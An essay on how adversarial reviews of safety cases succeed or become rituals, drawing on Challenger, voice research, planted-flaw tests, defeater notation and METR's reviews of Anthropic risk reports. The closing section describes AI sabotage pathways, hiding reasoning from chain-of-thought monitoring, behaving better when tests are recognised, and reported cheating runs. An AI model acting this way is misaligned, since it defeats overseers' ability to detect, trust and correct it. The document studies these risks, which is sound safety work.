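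The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar view and abandoned it about a year into her research. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes the launch as a mistake, not misconduct. She found that several supposed violations of NASA's rules had followed the rules exactly. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves recommended earlier flights with damaged O-rings, and each safe return made the damage look more normal. Hindsight also affected the inquiry. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. (Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah had said anything in favour of launching, which is compatible with some people having privately supported it.)

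On the night before the Challenger launch, according to Vaughan (1997) in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, everyone applied the usual rules. NASA expected its managers to attack any engineering argument and to insist on numbers. Thiokol's argument was weak by that standard, because it recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F but its hurried charts included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. Vaughan thinks that it made sense to demand numbers from people who wanted to launch, but that engineers' hunches should have been enough to stop a launch.

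If the Commission is right, a challenger needs protection from the customer, and objections need a route to the approver that middle managers cannot block. Vaughan's account is more troubling for review designers, because in it Marshall's managers were doing what good challengers do. They questioned the evidence hard, but the argument they attacked was a warning. A review that tests defeaters as severely as safety claims will reject many true defeaters, because a doubt usually starts with less evidence than the claim it threatens. Accepting hunches would cause more false alarms, and a launch postponed for every hunch may never take place, but NASA was used to delays and had already delayed *Challenger* three times.

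Vaughan had far more time than the Commission and used more of the record, so her evidence that people were following rules is strong. But it does not rule out customer pressure, because one of the habits they followed was deferring to managers and customers. Boisjoly objected to her account for a different reason, saying "You make us sound like puppets".

Both accounts agree that the engineers' continuing opposition never reached the people who needed to know about it. During Thiokol's half hour off the line, people in Alabama and Florida expected the launch to be cancelled, and the top decision-maker from Marshall was listing the people to call to cancel it. An engineer might have stopped the launch by speaking up when Reinartz asked for comments. This was harder to see at the time, because the engineers in Utah did not know that anyone at the other sites was on their side.

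### Silence from futility

Boisjoly told the Commission that he saw no point in doing more once the managers had heard him out. Many employees do not make their case at all, and fear is only one of the reasons.

In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 percent of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared the consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from an article by Detert, Burris and Harrison, who also studied a large multinational company. There, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor. They note that people often keep quiet about routine problems because they don't want to waste their time.

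In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, a smaller share, 25 percent, cited futility. That was just below the share who cited fears about labels and relationships, and slightly above the 22.5 percent who cited fear of punishment. Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers divide up fear. People could give several reasons, so the percentages cannot be added together. The 40 interviewees were part-time business students, mostly early in their careers, who may have had more to fear than the average worker. None of these studies covered safety reviewers in particular, but together they suggest that much of the silence would remain even if people were promised they would not be punished.

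Feeling powerless also seems to contribute to silence. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found this in two surveys and a laboratory experiment, according to a summary by NYU Stern. The experiment is useful because a survey alone cannot show whether powerlessness makes people silent or whether silent people come to feel powerless.

People can also learn to keep quiet by watching what happens to others, as some interviewees had. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet about something, 26 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. If five reviewers have all seen the same manager brush off comments, they may all withhold the same finding, and an approver who counts five separate reviews without objections would be badly misled.

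A challenger who thinks raising faults is futile may search less as well as report less. Suppose a safety case contains ten serious faults, and each day of work uncovers a fifth of those that remain. The challenger has other things to do, and continues only while a day's work leads to an average of at least 0.2 changes to the case, or one change every five days. How long the challenger searches then depends on how often the author changes the case in response to the findings.

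| Findings that lead to a change | Days of searching | Faults found | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| One in five | 4 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| One in ten | 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

An author who acts on a tenth of the findings gets about a fiftieth of the changes, because the challenger also looks less. These numbers are invented, and real challengers have a sense of duty and may be under contract to work a fixed number of days. But they can spend those days reading without much attention. The approver sees findings fall from nine to two and may conclude that the safety cases are getting better.

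### Long documents with no natural end

Some challengers are willing to continue but have too much to read. The work grows faster than the length of the safety case, because many faults lie in how its parts fit together. A case with 20 claims has 190 pairs of claims that might contradict each other, and a case with 200 claims has 19,900, which is more than any reviewer checks.

People in NASA's reviews before *Challenger* coped with the load by working longer and by summarizing. A booster manager told Vaughan that they were "getting buried", with staff working overtime to finish the procedures for the next flight. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and the contradictory data was lost along the way. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paper from the readiness reviews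 for the last flight.

Warnings also lose force when there are many. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same top category of danger as the booster joints. Boisjoly wrote in 1985 that a failure could be a catastrophe, but Vaughan argues that his readers saw this as a standard term from the forms they filled in every day. A reviewer who finds "catastrophic" beside several hundred hazards in a log has similar trouble telling which warnings are unusually serious.

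Challengers also have trouble knowing when to stop looking for defeaters. If the company tests the robot on wet concrete, a challenger can ask about oil, ice or a worn brake, and then whether the water in the test was as deep as the puddle in the loading bay. Every answer rests on evidence that someone could doubt. The search has no clear endpoint, and a list of resolved defeaters contains only those that somebody thought of. In practice, the search usually ends when time or money runs out. A tired reviewer can stop much earlier, after asking the obvious questions, and the log will look just as complete.

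Approvers get tired too. Thomson considered fatigue the most underrated influence on foreign policy. He thought officials who had worked on Vietnam for four to seven years had lost their freshness and imagination and become irritable and defensive. This was one observer's impression, but an approver needs freshness and imagination to take an unfamiliar objection seriously late in a project.

### What closeness is good for

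Outside challengers have no ties to the author, but they can lack the knowledge that comes from working closely with the author. Boisjoly worried about the cold because he had handled the sooty parts himself. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they did not stop the flights either. They inspected only now and then, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious.

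A challenge exposes a fault only if the challenger notices it and reports it. Suppose an insider would notice 80 percent of serious faults but report only 40 percent of those, while an outsider would notice only 30 percent but report 95 percent of those. The insider would expose 32 percent of the faults and the outsider about 29 percent. With figures like these, choosing one over the other makes little difference. Making it safer for the insider to speak, perhaps through a formal dissent channel, would expose more faults, as would giving the outsider the test logs and time alone with the technicians.

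Insiders can also influence decisions in ways that an organization chart does not show. Dekker and Nyce describe nurses who get doctors to act by choosing which symptoms to report and how urgent to sound. Thomson, despite his criticism, conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or resigned earlier. Someone who leaves in protest loses even that small influence, although the people who stay are poorly placed to judge how much they have.

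## How can a ritual be told from a real test?

An approver usually has to judge a review from its file. The file isn't enough to establish whether the review was a ritual, but some signs are worth checking, and most take less than an hour.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that led to a substantive change | Many reviews without a change suggest that challengers find little or that authors ignore them | Whether reviewers tested one sound case well |
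| Mix of trivial and serious comments | A log full of spelling and layout suggests that nobody examined the argument | Whether the serious comments were about the right things |
| Who closed each comment | If the author closed them all, perhaps nobody else read the replies | Whether a challenger who agreed to closure was convinced or just tired |
| A statement, dated before the review, of what would sink the claim | The author accepted that the claim could fail | Whether anybody looked for the fatal evidence |
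| Whether the approver could still refuse on the day of the review | The review could have affected the decision | Whether the approver would really have refused |

### Reading the signs

The share of findings that led to a substantive change is zero for the robot's log, which ended with "3 of 3 closed". An approver who knows little about engineering can work this out by comparing the safety case before and after the review. But the share depends on what people count. If a reviewer adds 97 spelling corrections to three good objections, the share can be at most 3 percent. One ban on robots in the loading bay may also matter more than twenty small repairs.

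Sorting comments into trivial and serious can be difficult. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compared the marks that two experts gave to the same defeaters, all written by a language model. The experts marked how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where, and why. For a car's adaptive cruise control, they gave the same mark for the "why" in 42 of 75 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.024. The highest of the six kappas in the study was 0.442. Kappa tends to be low when, as here, both experts give most defeaters the top mark, because they would often agree by chance. But 42 out of 75 is still poor agreement. The experts were rating quality, and people might agree more easily about severity.

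Gaps in coverage are probably easier to agree on. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, with subtypes such as human error, configuration and environmental factors, and offers them as a checklist. Two people who disagree about whether wet floors are a "major" problem can still agree that no comment in the log addresses environmental factors. The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments, so a log that covers every category isn't very reassuring.

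A statement of what would disprove the claim might read "the robot does not stop safely if it slides even once in 59 runs on wet concrete". Once the author has signed this, they cannot easily explain away a slide as a set-up error. Agreeing on the condition early also helps challengers. Mulloy's complaint about a new launch rule on the eve of the *Challenger* launch would have been weaker if everyone had agreed on a minimum temperature months earlier. But an author can choose a condition that nobody expects to occur, such as "unless the robot kills someone".

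*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks for the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The reviewers wanted this because Google DeepMind's argument depended on its model lacking certain abilities, including enough awareness of its own situation. Some of those abilities make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add them. The reviewers also could not tell from the public documents whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

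That uncertainty matters for the last sign in the table. If the company delivered forty robots on Monday and held the review on Thursday, the reviewers were probably not deciding anything. But a late review can still be a real test, because a company can recall robots, so the approver should ask whether anybody had the power and budget to stop using the system.

### Few changes, and changes for show

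A good author may write a safety case that needs no changes, so a lack of changes doesn't by itself show that the review was a ritual. It is stronger evidence of a poor review when the case has more claims. Suppose one claim in ten is false. A good review that exposes 80 percent of false claims will force a change to about 8 percent of all claims, and a poor review that exposes 10 percent will force a change to about 1 percent. For a safety case with ten claims, the good review has a 43 percent chance of forcing no changes and the poor one has a 90 percent chance, so this outcome is only about twice as likely with the poor review. With fifty claims, the chances are 1.5 percent and 60 percent, so it is about 39 times as likely with the poor review.

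The objection is still partly valid after fifty claims. If the authors are careful and only one claim in a hundred is false, a good review will leave all fifty unchanged about two-thirds of the time. An approver who sees a long run without changes knows that either the authors are excellent or the reviews are weak, and the authors will usually favour the first explanation.

The other objection is that authors will make changes for show once somebody counts them. An author could leave an obvious gap in the draft for reviewers to find, or lower the stated confidence from 95 to 94 percent. This resembles defeater hacking, and counting changes can't prevent it. An approver can pick a few changes at random and ask what people in the warehouse will now do differently, or what the new evidence could have shown if the claim were false. A barrier across the loading bay easily passes that check. An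 author could still fake a few good changes, but doing so may take more work than testing the robot.

### What practitioners report

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and 16 had reviewed cases. All 19 had used some form of review to gain confidence, but only five described interrogation, the study's term for a reviewer taking each step of the argument and asking whether the lower claims support the higher one. Those who described it usually contrasted it with checking spelling, notation or style. One participant thought that people relied on peer review more than they should.

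Twelve participants had used defeaters. One participant's team had already produced safety cases for several releases of its product when it first searched systematically for doubts. It found about 25 previously unseen problems, around 12 of them hard to fix. The earlier work had probably caught only a small share of problems of this kind. If it had caught 80 percent, the 25 left over would imply about 125 to begin with, which seems like a lot. This is one person's recollection, though, and the team might have found some of the problems just by setting aside time to look again, without a new method.

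Six participants said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. Fourteen had used them to communicate with interested parties, for example by showing decision-makers how mature the case was. The interviewers counted only what people mentioned, so six may be too low. The participants also came from the researchers' own professional networks and were probably more interested in the subject than most. Even so, the difference between the two counts is worrying, because a review that mainly serves to reassure people can succeed without finding anything.

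Besides the lack of a stopping point for defeaters, participants mentioned that authors could often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then resolve it, which might raise confidence artificially. Nine of the 19 worried about how anyone could know that a method of assessing confidence was trustworthy.

### Planting known flaws

The most direct way to address that worry is to plant flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. Because the organizer knows the flaws exist, a low count points to a weak review rather than excellent authors.

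Suppose the robot company puts ten flaws into a copy of its safety case and the reviewers find four. The best estimate of their detection rate is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 percent. If a claim has a 0.9 chance of being true before the review, and reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of true claims, the earlier formula gives a 3 to 10 percent chance that a surviving claim is false. If the company planted 100 flaws and the reviewers found 40, the interval would narrow to between 30 and 50 percent, and the chance that a surviving claim is false to between 6 and 8 percent. The company could spread the 100 flaws over ten reviews, since nobody would put that many into one document.

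A small test is much better at exposing a very weak review than at measuring a decent one. Reviewers who normally catch half of such flaws would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tries. This assumes they find or miss each flaw independently. If they were tired, they may have missed several for the same reason, and the real uncertainty is larger.

The organizer should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to every sentence will find every flaw. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) scored people against a list of 48 known flaws in a design, using recall (the share of the known flaws that a person found) and precision (the share of a person's reported flaws that were real). Someone who reported 60 flaws, 24 of them on the list, would have a recall of 50 percent and a precision of 40 percent. Some of the other 36 could be real flaws missing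 from the list. The researchers rechecked their own list after the first experiment.

No published experiment seems to have planted flaws in a full safety case and counted what experienced reviewers found. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of document. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 40 percent of the software developers who reviewed code containing a security vulnerability found it. Many of those who missed it said they had been looking for other defects or had found some. This was their own explanation, but it suggests that finding easy defects can distract reviewers from a serious one. Correcting a spelling mistake may also make a reviewer feel that the review is going well.

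Omissions seem to be especially hard to find. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested a language model, GPT-4o, on 33 flawed descriptions of research. The model caught 19 or 20 of the 22 flaws that were bad design choices, but only five of the 11 that were omissions of something necessary. With so few omissions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 77 percent. The researchers also compared several versions of their method, and with only 33 flaws, none of the differences between neighbouring versions was statistically significant. A company comparing a new review procedure with its old one will have the same problem.

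*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes an experiment that a safety department could copy. A software agent planted nine flaws in each of 47 design documents, 423 in all. Every document then went through the same four kinds of review, so the researchers could compare them on identical flaws. Of the nine flaws in each document, three were missing decisions, three conflicted with requirements that appeared only in a conversation outside the document, and three were visible on the page, such as a claim of ten events beside a list of twelve.

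For the robot, the organizer might contradict a braking distance given elsewhere, delete the sentence that limits the tests to dry floors, and describe a second brake sensor that the robot doesn't have. Reviewers who see only the document can find the contradiction and might notice the deletion, but they can't tell that the sensor doesn't exist. The Nimrod's non-existent fire suppression system was a flaw of that kind. Planting ten contradictions would therefore overstate how well a document-only review finds flaws.

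Somebody also has to check that the planted flaws are fair. *Tampered ML* (2026) put realistic flaws into published designs for machine-learning experiments to see whether leading AI models would notice. Human validators saw the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and consequential. If validators can't see why the altered robot case is worse, the company shouldn't blame reviewers for missing the flaw.

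Planting flaws has limits that better organization won't remove. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, so if nobody at the company has thought of wet floors, the test can't include them, though flaws from old accident reports help a little. Reviewers who know about the test may also search harder than usual, and the score would then overstate how well they do in ordinary reviews. If they never know which documents contain planted flaws, they may search harder every time, which would be welcome. The organizer has to keep a list of the flaws, hide it from the author and the reviewers, and make sure the altered copy never reaches the approver.

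### What the record must hold

Most of the signs depend on records that ordinary comment logs don't contain. Many authors draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where rectangles stand for claims, circles stand for evidence, and arrows join them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines GSN in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), which is meant for approvers and other readers as well as authors. Version 3 added symbols for recording challenges. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects this addition with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

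A dashed line with an open arrowhead means "challenges". It can point at a claim, at a piece of evidence, or at the arrow between them. For the robot, the log entry about the worker's leg would point at the claim's rectangle. The objection about wet floors would point at the arrow between the 1,000 dry stops and the claim, because the stops did happen and the doubt is about what they prove. If a challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross through whatever it defeated. Without a cross, the challenge is unresolved, and a reader can see this on the same page as the claim. Authors can also draw a challenge to a challenge, so the reply about tyre standards would appear in the diagram, where others could challenge it. SCSC warns that using the notation doesn't by itself make an argument good, and that the argument still needs review and challenge.

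Some of Diemert's interviewees hesitated to leave resolved defeaters in the final safety case because they worried that readers who didn't know the method would criticize the system unfairly. That is understandable, but an approver who sees only the cleaned-up diagram is missing most of the evidence of how hard anyone tried to challenge the safety case.

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the search for defeaters as part of the safety case, much as engineers keep a hazard log. They suggest that software could mark a gap in the argument with an unsupported claim that amounts to "something missing here", as a constant reminder. The record should also include the conscious decision they require about each remaining doubt. They also propose a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, but if it works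 too independently, its objections may have little to do with the original argument. Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are when they proposed them.

The Defeater Card is the most detailed form for recording a single doubt. Gohar and colleagues based it on 16 criteria from a survey of 46 papers. The right-hand column below shows how someone might fill one in for the robot.

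| Part of the card | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | WET-01, version 1, open |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | All 1,000 stops were on dry floors; raised in review |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | Water reduces grip; the robot could hit someone |
| Who? | Automated tools, people's expertise | Mechanical engineer; no tools |
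| When? | Trigger, frequency, stage of the system's life | Rain or mopping; weekly; in use |
| Where? | Component, operating conditions | Tyres and brakes; loading bay |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, their reliability, limitations, residual risks | Barrier in wet weather; someone may forget to close it |

The card also has space for comments. Using it would have made it harder to reduce the wet-floor objection to "Clarify floor conditions in section 3". But it has no field for who closed the doubt, and Gohar and colleagues advise recording professional background rather than personal identifiers, to protect privacy. An organization that wants to use the signs above would need to add fields for who agreed to closure, the wording of the claim before and after, and the approver's deadline for deciding.

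Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for a drone and for a molecular program, a device that carries out logic with DNA, and released twelve more. They left user studies for later, so nobody knows whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws or take up time they could have spent looking for them. A complete card can also contain a weak answer. The drone card lists radar clutter and a partly blocked view among the reasons sensors might disagree, but the proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun. That may help with glare, which the card also mentions, but not with radar clutter. The card does list the doubt as open and describe the remaining risks, so a reviewer could spot the mismatch.

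### Language models as reviewers

Language models can produce defeaters in seconds, and some are good. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam and one for a drone's battery. Human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them and missed 17. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone. One was that the drone might have to dodge repeated interference, such as attacks by birds, which happen quite often.

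The 17 missed defeaters tended to question an unstated assumption, such as that a 10 MHz signal was the right one to monitor. This is a serious weakness in a challenger, because the robot's safety case also fails on an unstated assumption, that the floor is dry. But GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and current ones may do much better.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a later study in which eight practitioners used a model while working on safety cases. They added about 32 percent of the model's defeaters to their cases. About 30 percent of all defeaters in the study came only from the model, and about 23 percent came only from people. Only about 5 percent of the model's defeaters could not be fixed.

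Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, are much more sceptical. They surveyed 14 works for NASA and concluded that none had shown that the tools work. The test cases were small academic examples, often from papers older than the models, so a model might have been repeating defeaters from its training data. People would also have to supervise the output, which is a different task from reviewing a case themselves, and nobody had measured how well they do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with the cheaper alternative of giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

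The memory problem applies to *CoDefeater*'s matches with the collider case, but less to the new defeaters that practitioners accepted for their own work. The point about supervision seems stronger, and it will still hold as models improve.

A model's false objections take time to answer, and answering them can affect people's confidence in the safety case. Viger considers such mistakes fairly harmless because false doubt leads to too much caution and not to danger, but that doesn't account for these effects. Suppose a model writes 500 objections to the robot's safety case overnight. At ten minutes each, reading and answering them takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks, and the objection about the wet floor may be number 312. The experience described in *To Err is AI* (2024) suggests this is realistic. The organizers received 200 reports of flaws in a language model and found that judging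 each one was like a small peer review. They sent most back at the first stage because the flaws were insignificant.

Afterwards, the approver reads "500 of 500 closed". If the experiments on inoculation and certainty apply to approvers, seeing hundreds of false objections rebutted could give this approver false confidence in the claim and make them harder to persuade later, particularly if a model with a reputation for brilliance wrote the objections.

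Another model could filter the objections. Rohlinger and colleagues trained one to predict experts' marks and report a good average score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But they trained it only on objections that the two experts had marked the same way, so it has little basis for judging those on which experts disagree, and those may most need a careful reader.

Models can also review a whole safety case. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested four models in *LLMs as Judges*, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. They found the reviews useful but sometimes invented or too generic, and concluded that people still had to refine them. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which doesn't show how many flaws a model would miss. They also report that when a safety case runs to hundreds of pages, human reviewers struggle to find the argument in the text and may comment on the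 presentation instead. A model might help by comparing every pair of claims in a long case and giving reviewers only the contradictions.

Before relying on a model for this, the company could give it the copy with the ten planted flaws and check how many it finds, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it flags the missing sentence about dry floors.

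## What have outside reviews of AI risk reports changed?

Since October 2025, the evaluation group METR has published several reviews of risk reports by the AI developer Anthropic. METR lists its objections, and in three of the reviews it also records how the list changed after revisions to the report.

A risk report is a safety case written mostly in prose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for requirements that the company's safety policy might later impose. They concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

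The argument has the usual tree structure, with nine pathways by which the harm might come about, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning its successor's training data, or copying itself off the company's computers. Three broader claims, if true, make all nine less likely: Claude Opus 4, the main model in question, was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

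### Separate marks for reasoning and agreement

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each major claim separately on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim, based on the report or on other sources. A reviewer can therefore call an argument weak and still accept its conclusion. That is reasonable, since the warehouse robot may grip wet concrete even if the tests covered only dry floors.

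METR also rates the severity of each objection. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews, which is almost guaranteed by its agreement with all three conclusions. The number of significant issues mostly reflects how well Anthropic argued.

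| Review | Significant issues | Minor issues | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | Agree |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Agree |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | Agree |

The first number in each pair comes from METR's earlier review and the second from its review of the revised report.

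### A wrong answer in the pilot

METR began the pilot review in August 2025 with an unredacted draft and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing such thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly.

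Anthropic first replied that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information on the subject alongside another model. METR's questions exposed a miscommunication inside the company and sped up changes in its practice.

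A reviewer who read only the finished document could hardly have found this mistake, and the same is true of the Nimrod's missing fire suppression system. METR found the mistake because it was given an answer that already sounded satisfactory and still asked what it was based on.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but it was a weak test. If one in five relevant employees had known enough to expose a false answer, a single interview would have had an 80 percent chance of missing it. METR acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

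The number of issues roughly halved during the pilot, but some issues in the final review were new, so the drop doesn't show how many were fixed. METR published only the final review, so readers can see that Anthropic fixed a good deal but can't see most of what it fixed.

### Two versions of one review

METR changed this practice for its next review, which was of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the version that Anthropic shared on 11 February 2026. Anthropic received a draft of the review on 25 February and sent back a revised report six days later. METR reviewed the revision separately and published both reviews in March. It recommends that readers use the first review, because that one covers the report as METR originally received it.

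Anyone can compare the two reviews, and an author who expects the first review to become public has a reason to be careful with the first draft.

The revision resolved two significant and six minor issues. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR pointed out that such goals could plausibly arise at other stages. The second was that Anthropic had not clearly said which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Ideally, it would have said so in a form that a test could prove wrong. Two of the minor issues were single sentences that Anthropic had given no reasons for.

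METR rated 15 claims in each version, and only one rating changed. METR had "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's current training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and after the revision it agreed fully and found the reasoning sufficient. It still agreed with the overall conclusion and still found significant issues with the reasoning behind it.

Most of the significant issues that remained needed experiments to resolve. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognize tests and might behave better in them, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. For instance, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which the previous model did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from the assessment. Six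 days was probably too little time to settle that, though it was enough to clarify some paragraphs.

METR dropped three objections after Anthropic sent it private information that readers cannot check. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on secretly completing suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both adjustments make sense, because the errors probably overstated the model's ability but could still be a sign of poor checking.

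Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks by the time METR finished its review. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because those weeks had passed without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The people who approved the release could not have had that evidence.

### Agreeing for different reasons

METR relied even more on outside evidence in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

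METR thought this last step was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also objected that a model could be dangerous well before it fully replaced researchers. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, AI progress could speed up enormously even while people still chose the direction of research.

METR said it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

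Months of public use are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can't automate a whole field, because somebody would probably have noticed and said so if it could. They are weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would also have behaved well during those months.

Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and would have called some issues critical if the answers were inadequate. How severe METR judged an objection to be therefore depended partly on when it reviewed the argument. Someone deciding in February whether to approve the release would have faced the same gaps in the argument without the reasons METR later had for discounting them.

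### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's case on automated research rested mainly on a survey answered by 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer show its limits. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

Eleven participants chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

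METR first objected to this in March, because the sabotage report used the same survey and gave the result as 0 of 16. METR said this somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured people to change their answers. But it rated the issue minor and wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones.

That turned out to be wrong. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and, in Anthropic's view, "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the published summary inaccurate and rated the problem significant. It suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction, so it left the issue out of its updated review.

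By then METR had also seen summaries of the follow-up conversations, though not the conversations themselves, and had no reason to expect that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone. There is also a good case for following up, because someone who says that a model can already replace a researcher may have found something important or may have misread the question. Asking is the obvious way to find out, though many authors would have treated the objection as settled without doing so.

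But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers pointed to higher risk. Contacting the 11 who said "unlikely" as well would have taken 11 more messages. If a quarter of all participants had misunderstood the question, regardless of how they answered, that would include about three of those 11, and a conversation might have moved some of them toward higher risk.

Correcting the summary didn't make the survey much more informative either. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a researcher, they would all have ticked "unlikely" and Anthropic could still have reported 0 of 16, even though a 40 percent chance would hardly support a claim of very low risk. METR proposed adding an answer such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

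The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a record of how much access each person had to the model and for how long.

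METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work, based on its own experiments with software developers. In the best-known experiment, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Because people can overestimate a model's effect as well as underestimate it, the survey is unreliable, but this does not show that it was too reassuring.

### From a veto to redactions

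Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the March and May reviews. The two organizations had a nondisclosure agreement, and because they were still piloting the process, Anthropic had a general veto as well as the right to redact sensitive information. It did not veto either review. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and the May review had no redactions.

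An unused veto can still affect what readers learn. If a company blocks the least favourable reviews, the published ones will be more favourable than the average. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if one had been blocked. It is harder to know whether a reviewer wrote more gently because a veto existed, since a list of redactions would not show this. METR said in both reviews that it wanted to move towards an arrangement where the company could only redact.

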